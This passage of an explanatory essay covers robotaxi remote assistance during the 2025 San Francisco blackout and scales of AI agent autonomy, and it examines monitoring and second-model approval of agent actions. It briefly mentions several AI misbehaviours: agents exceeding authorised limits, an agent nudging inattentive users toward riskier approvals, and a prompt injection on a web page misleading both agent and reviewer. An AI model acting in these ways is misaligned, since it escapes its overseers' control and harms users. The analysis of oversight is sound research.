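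Waymo shares all requests among one large pool of assistants, which shortens waits because any qualified assistant who is free can take the next one. But a pool helps only when different cars need help at different times. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Doing so reduces the number of vehicles in the formula and is usually faster than training more assistants.

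### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that going ahead was the safest choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

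Waymo later said, according to The Voice of San Francisco, that its cars coped well early in the blackout and made more of these checks as the outage continued into the evening. The most detailed public figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly twice per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, and someone had to retrieve it in the rest.

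Some of the stops blocked emergency services. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Another Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and the dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold eight minutes later. Waymo cars also held up seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

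Waymo's hotline for emergency services had the same kind of problem as its cars. Dispatchers called it 31 times, mostly between 3 and 8 p.m., and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That evening, the dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Refusing new passengers does not clear cars that have already stopped. The city counted 42 reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count is probably low because staff were too busy to record every incident. The city also could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

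Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency workers moved immobilised cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two by emergency workers. The city has records of at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved the cars.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who proposed liability modes for automated cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits most of the evidence, since the cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times. But asking for confirmation was part of the cars' design. The rule probably seemed cautious for one car at one broken light, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars followed it at once.

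A pool of assistants that covers several cities should give some protection against a surge in one of them. If requests had risen fivefold from 829 cars in a fleet of 3,000 and stayed the same elsewhere, the total would have roughly doubled. Assistants who were normally busy less than half the time could have kept up. Either requests rose far more than that, or Waymo had less spare capacity than it needed. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which.

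Waymo's main remedy was to let cars at dark signals proceed without asking for help during a regional power cut. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now do this by sending a message about the power cut to its whole fleet. This changes what the cars are allowed to do alone, though perhaps not much about their ability to cross a junction. One large human decision now replaces thousands of small ones, so if someone sends the message by mistake, or while police officers are directing traffic by hand, the error could reach every car in the area.

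### Does a car that asks for help count as autonomous?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide how often their staff help because the numbers would show "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are" (quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*). Markey makes a similar argument. All seven companies refused to tell him how often people intervene.

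The companies answer that advising a car is different from controlling it. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's safety chief called an assistant's guidance "just one additional input", as quoted by The Blaze, though he agreed that people help the cars through difficult situations. The software does all the steering and braking, avoids collisions without waiting for a person, and can reject the assistant's suggestions. Waymo also says that its cars send fewer help requests per mile than they used to, but it doesn't give the rate.

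Waymo's ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 cars rules out continuous remote driving, since one person cannot steer 43 cars. Human Progress treats the ratio as proof that the cars handle nearly everything alone, but it only loosely limits how often they could get help. If each assistant handled two requests a minute, the 70 could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour, so the staff could answer one request every 2.8 miles. That is more frequent than the remote sessions Cruise reported for its cars in 2023, which occurred every four to five miles. Waymo's real rate is very likely much lower than one request every 2.8 miles, but this cannot be determined from its staffing figures.

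In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. This suggests that the cars became better at getting around such obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions could have gone up or down.

Under SAE's J3016, giving a car advice does not count as driving it, so a car that asks for advice can still be at level 4. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that the level depends on what the car does while it waits for advice. In his view, it belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitably safe stop. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for such a stop, and cites the cars that appeared to halt in junctions and traffic lanes during the blackout.

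Smith's test is more useful than counting requests, because a car that requests advice every mile but can always park safely without an answer depends on people for convenience, while one that requests it once a month but blocks an ambulance until somebody replies depends on them for safety. Both cars make most driving decisions independently, so both are autonomous systems in this field's terms. The disagreement is about the one remaining decision, how to proceed when the software has low confidence, and about who bears the consequences if nobody is free to make it.

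### Where assistants work and what licence they hold

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They must have a local driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. Only staff in the United States handle crashes and other complex events. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only company in the inquiry that used overseas assistants, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US licence. Motional exempts a few people from its licence requirement because a disability prevents them from getting one.

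In his report, Markey objects to the longer delay on the line, the risk to data security, and the lack of a US driving test. The objection about delay is weak for remote assistance, as the half-second round trip shows, though it would be strong for remote driving. The objection about the driving test is stronger, because someone who has to say whether traffic must stop for a bus needs to know the local law. But a test on such questions would be better evidence of that knowledge than a general licence, which an assistant in Michigan might have earned 20 years ago.

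At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's product director said that the assistants' location had made no difference in the blackout. That is plausible, because a shortage of available assistants causes the same queue wherever they work. But the statement does not address the security concern about staff abroad, which also applies on normal days. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, has also questioned Waymo's use of staff abroad.

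### Rules in 2026

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Zoox is a partial exception, because the federal permission it needed to operate its unusual vehicles includes conditions on training and reporting. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for federal oversight of the industry's remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he wanted the agency to investigate. He has said that he is also working on a bill to restrict how companies use such staff.

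States have gone further. California sets training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro, another company in the inquiry, says that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants before adding them to Nuro's permits. A 2024 law also requires companies in California to have a phone line from 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds; the longest call during the blackout lasted more than 50 minutes.

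The phone rule covers only one of the two queues, so a company could answer every firefighter in ten seconds and still leave its cars waiting several minutes for advice. To detect such delays, regulators would need to know how many requests remote staff answer per mile, how long the slowest answers take, and what the cars do in the meantime. Waymo treats such figures as trade secrets. San Francisco has asked California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, to reject confidentiality claims for the number, length and location of stoppages, because they happen on public streets and affect public services.

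On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new state rules would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets. San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans too, with stricter requirements as a company adds cars. It also wants companies to rehearse the plans with the city's emergency services, including on the road.

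## Since 2023: how much AI agents may do without asking

When a robotaxi's software cannot interpret a street, it sends a question to a remote assistant. AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with tools, similarly send questions to their users, but about a far wider range of work. A coding agent, for example, might read a program's files, rewrite several of them, run tests and publish the result. Its user can approve every command, or let it work unattended and check the outcome afterwards.

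Since 2023, researchers have proposed several scales for how much an AI agent may do without asking, and many borrow from older scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, traces the idea of levels back through SAE's driving scale to the ten levels of 1978.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after what the user does.

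The comparison uses the same agent, tools and request at every level. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| User's role | Who plans the work | What the agent brings to the user | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | Suggested searches, summaries and code, when the user wants them | The user is in charge throughout |
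| 2. Collaborator | Both: the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it | Progress and obstacles, while each works on separate tasks | Edit the agent's work or take over a task |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, after hearing the user's comments | Questions about which research to explore and which sources to trust | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Requests for passwords and for approval of important actions | Approve or reject |
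| 5. Observer | Agent | A log of its activity | Switch the agent off |

The levels differ, for example, in what the agent does when an article is behind a paywall. At level 2, the agent reports that it cannot read the article, and the user decides whether to get access or skip it. At level 4, the agent asks for login details and, if it gets none, carries on without the article. At level 5, it keeps trying to solve the problem or changes its plan to avoid it, and the user may never learn that the finished report lacks an important source.

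The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent might choose a bulleted document and ask the user to confirm, leaving the user to notice that there were other choices. Endsley and Kiris suspected that a similar change, from working out a decision to receiving one, caused the loss of awareness in their experiment.

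Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve whatever they are shown. An agent whose objectives conflict with the user's could also gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A level 4 agent also has to recognise which actions are important enough to need approval, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open.

### Autonomy as a design choice

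Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes sums all day without supervision. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

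Developers can add an approval step to a capable agent, but capability still affects which levels of autonomy are worth choosing. A developer could let an agent work alone even if it gets half its steps wrong, but few people would want to use it.

The separation is harder to maintain in the test Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user's help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

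Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent scores 60% alone and 85% with approvals, so it is at level 4. The developer then installs a better model, changes nothing else, and the agent scores 82% alone. It is now at level 5, although its users still have the same controls. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how much user involvement its developers designed it for.

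Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. To check the limit, an evaluator would also need to test whether the agent stops when a user does not approve.

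A level does not measure risk either. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to do so. A safety test might count only the first as a success, but the two agents pose similar risks.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at higher ones. In its short description of level 5, the user can only monitor the agent, whereas Feng and colleagues also include an emergency off-switch. An organisation using the shorter description could build a level 5 agent without an off-switch.

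In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) let an agent's level of autonomy vary with the task, the context and the way the team works together. They consider whether an agent may carry out a task, split it into smaller tasks, start new ones, or change how the team collaborates. The same agent might start tasks freely on an experimental prototype but need a person's confirmation on medical software.

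Hasan and colleagues compare their five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with the ten levels of the 1978 scale. Their level 2 corresponds to levels 5 and 6 on the older scale, and their level 3 to levels 6 and 7. So an agent at level 6 on the older scale, which acts unless a person stops it, could be at level 2 or 3 on the new one. The researchers have illustrated their model with one tool for analysing software requirements, but have not tested whether the model helps teams work better.

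### What the driving levels leave out

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scheme for describing progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. They describe levels of performance and a series of roles for AI: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. More capable AI makes the later roles possible, but people can still choose an earlier one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes *Levels of AGI* as a first step.

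These roles describe the AI, while those of Feng and colleagues describe the user. A "consultant" is an AI advising a person in the first scheme and a person advising the AI in the second. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the first and level 2 in the second. A company that adopts "consultant-level agents" therefore has to say whether the AI or the person is the consultant.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels more directly. An AI system at the lowest level can do only what its principal, meaning whoever directs it, dictates. Systems at higher levels need less direction. They think governance needs these distinctions because regulators might otherwise apply the same rules to a program that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently.

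The adaptation is less precise than the driving levels. J3016 describes one task, driving, and lists its parts, whereas an agent may do tasks as different as writing code and booking flights. A driving system also has an operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, such as motorways in dry weather, but few developers could list the conditions an agent might encounter on the internet.

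A level that describes only how much direction an agent needs also leaves out the fallback. It does not establish whether the agent can safely stop or who repairs the damage. A car can often stop beside the road, but if a user switches off an agent while it is moving a company's customer records to a new database, half the records may be in each database, and orders may keep arriving.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three dimensions: how much an agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can do. They profile systems including a Waymo car and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These profiles describe an agent much better than a single number does, but they still do not specify a fallback.

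Cihon and colleagues also scored several attributes separately when they inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run code that let them do almost anything a computer can do. Seven had access to both the internet and the computer they ran on, and seven received the rating for agents that never consult the user. Five applications had the highest rating on all three.

Two of the others show why separate scores are useful. GPT-Academic could take almost any action but always consulted the user, while AutoTx could use only a fixed set of tools but did not consult the user. Averaging the scores would make the two systems look alike, even though GPT-Academic depends on an attentive user and AutoTx on a safe choice of tools.

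The ratings are uncertain. The three raters' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on what actions the applications could take, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anyone, so "never" does not always mean that no person is involved while the application runs.

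Users also have trouble with these distinctions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers and companies disagree on what an agent is, and cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they did not know how much it would do. Drivers who confuse levels 2 and 3 of driving automation have a similar problem.

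### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their scale on who controls the steps of a program:

| Type of system | What the AI model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the order of steps | All the steps |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
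| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | Nothing |

With the first four types, developers write all the functions and can leave out dangerous ones, such as sending data to strangers. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create functions that nobody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such an agent could override human control, including the restrictions meant to keep it safe.

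Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also makes mistakes more likely to accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. They found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they favour systems that leave people some control.

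Their evidence comes from research literature, product descriptions and news reports. It gives good reasons to expect more harm at higher levels, but does not measure how often harm occurs at each level.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Military staff discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This supports giving people independent information as well as authority. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had authority too, but could not easily check the software's output.

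Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they think developers might justify one in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. They also suggest that some information may be so complex that a user who intervened would make the result worse.

The argument about closed environments is the stronger reply, provided the environment is in fact closed. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", so they might accept an agent that cannot leave a simulation. The argument about complexity raises a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. A user who cannot understand the work may make it worse by intervening, but also cannot tell when to use the off-switch.

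Coding agents make the dispute harder to resolve because they are built to write and run new code. A coding agent that asks for permission before each command is still fully autonomous under a literal reading of the table by Mitchell and colleagues, but well below level 5 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues. A rule against fully autonomous agents could therefore ban most coding agents or very few, depending on whose definition it used.

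### How people use Claude Code

Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks its user to approve each action. Users can also let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how people's habits changed as they gained experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
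| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In the comparison of automatic approval, the newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and the experienced users about 750. In the comparison of interruptions, the newer users had completed about ten sessions.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model release, which Anthropic took as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

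Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a harder task takes longer. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a later analysis by jellyfishresearch, reported that the longest 0.1% of agent sessions lasted more than an hour.

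Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that checking every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

In the sample, 0.8% of actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Some of these may have been part of tests.

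The study's main weakness is that Claude made most of the classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true percentages for human involvement may be lower. The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where results are easier to check than in law or medicine because people can run the code to see whether it works.

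### Monitoring or inattention

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. Someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, because they can stop a bad command before it starts, whereas someone who allows automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop one.

Letting agents act without approval for each command saves time. If a task involves 300 commands and a user spends five seconds on each, approving them takes 25 minutes. In a later study, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the time spent on approvals would add up. Anthropic opposes laws that would require approval of every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer.

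The less reassuring interpretation is that people grow tired of answering questions and stop paying attention. Bainbridge would have expected this from users whose agent rarely makes a serious mistake. The jellyfishresearch analysis found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns. It also found that agents produced the most code under little supervision, though that code was not necessarily better.

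The rise in interruptions does not rule out inattention. Suppose experienced users never interrupt during the 40% of sessions with automatic approval, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, the rate Anthropic found. Users would have to interrupt their manually approved sessions more often than before, but this could happen if they were attempting harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a possible explanation for the rise.

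People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise from 5% to 9% as slight.

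Experienced users may differ from newer ones in other ways too. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. The study's results may therefore partly reflect differences between casual and very heavy users, rather than changes in the same people over time.

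Researchers would need to know how many mistakes there were to catch before they could judge how well people are monitoring. A user who interrupts nine turns in 100 is doing well if ten of the 100 contained a serious mistake, but badly if 40 did. The study is good evidence that many people stop approving individual actions, but much weaker evidence that they supervise as effectively afterwards.

Agents can also reduce the need for constant monitoring by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation.

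Asking more questions helps only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary. Under a rule like Horvitz's threshold for acting or asking, an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

### Approval by a second model

Some developers now use another AI model to approve actions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Codex Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent. When an action would cross one of the agent's boundaries, a separate reviewer agent makes the final decision instead of the user.

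Suppose an agent makes 1,000 such requests and ten are harmful. If a second model reviews them and blocks 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, it will stop eight harmful actions, miss two, and block about ten harmless ones. A person who read every request carefully might stop nine harmful actions, but if they read only one in five and approved the rest without looking, they would stop about two. The second model could therefore be safer than a tired person, though less safe than an attentive one.

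The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges independently. But the reviewer and the agent may make the same mistakes if they have similar training or receive the same misleading information. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to send private files to a stranger, which could also mislead a reviewer that reads the whole page. Developers can show the reviewer only the user's original request and the proposed action, but then the reviewer may lack the context to recognise a legitimate exception.

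The user-based levels are also ambiguous when a second model gives the approval. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, provided it made the original request. If one agent gives a task to a second and approves its actions, the second is at level 4, with the first as "approver" and no person involved. An organisation that wants a human decision therefore has to require one explicitly.

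A sensible division would let the reviewer handle frequent, reversible actions and send rare, irreversible ones to a person, who would then have more time for each request. But if the reviewer classifies a problem as routine, the person won't see it, so someone also needs to check a sample of the reviewer's approvals.

### Who leads the research

AI companies also use agents to develop AI, and have begun to publish measures of how much of that work the agents lead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work that Claude led.

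OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

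Anthropic's figure covers a share of the company's work, while OpenAI's covers only successful tasks of a certain length. If 50 of 100 such tasks succeed and people intervene in 26 of those 50, the intervention rate by OpenAI's measure is 52%, and the failed tasks do not affect it. A company could lower this rate without improving its agents by assigning easier tasks or checking on the agents less often.

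Both companies are measuring their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In the earlier *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and studied usage data. Surveys capture how people experience the change, but this one also came from inside the company. Independent researchers would need access to the tasks, failures and records of interventions to check either company's claims.

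Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because success rose, better performance is a more likely explanation for the fall than people no longer checking, although Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Permission and behaviour

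OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had sometimes acted beyond what people had authorised. An agent's permitted autonomy can therefore differ from the autonomy it exercises. Assigning an agent to level 3 or 4 limits its behaviour only if something enforces the limit. An instruction not to change a database works only if the agent follows it, but withholding the database password works even if the agent ignores the instruction, unless it finds another way in.

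People can also give an agent less freedom than it could use well. Anthropic's figures on long turns suggest that this was happening with Claude Code, while other agents were exceeding their limits. More permission would help in the first case and tighter enforcement in the second, so a company needs to know what its agents do as well as what its settings allow.

Permission can become outdated during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence supporting it no longer applies, and may grow again later. For example, a company might allow an agent to trade shares by itself because it performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market suddenly becomes volatile, the agent may have to trade smaller amounts, ask a person to approve each trade, or only make recommendations,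 even though the agent itself has not changed.

An agent's permissions can also change between approval and action. Suppose the agent gets permission for a large trade, but the company reduces the agent's limit while the order is queued for the broker. A system that checks permission only when the agent makes its request will let the trade through. Shajari's system gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes, and checks the number again just before the action takes effect. If the order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to ask again.

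Shajari demonstrated this mechanism in only one setting, a simulated broker. The same problem can occur when an agent carries out the last step of a plan hours after a person approved it. A user may approve the deletion of an empty folder at nine o'clock, but a colleague may have saved a week's work in it by the time the agent deletes it at three.
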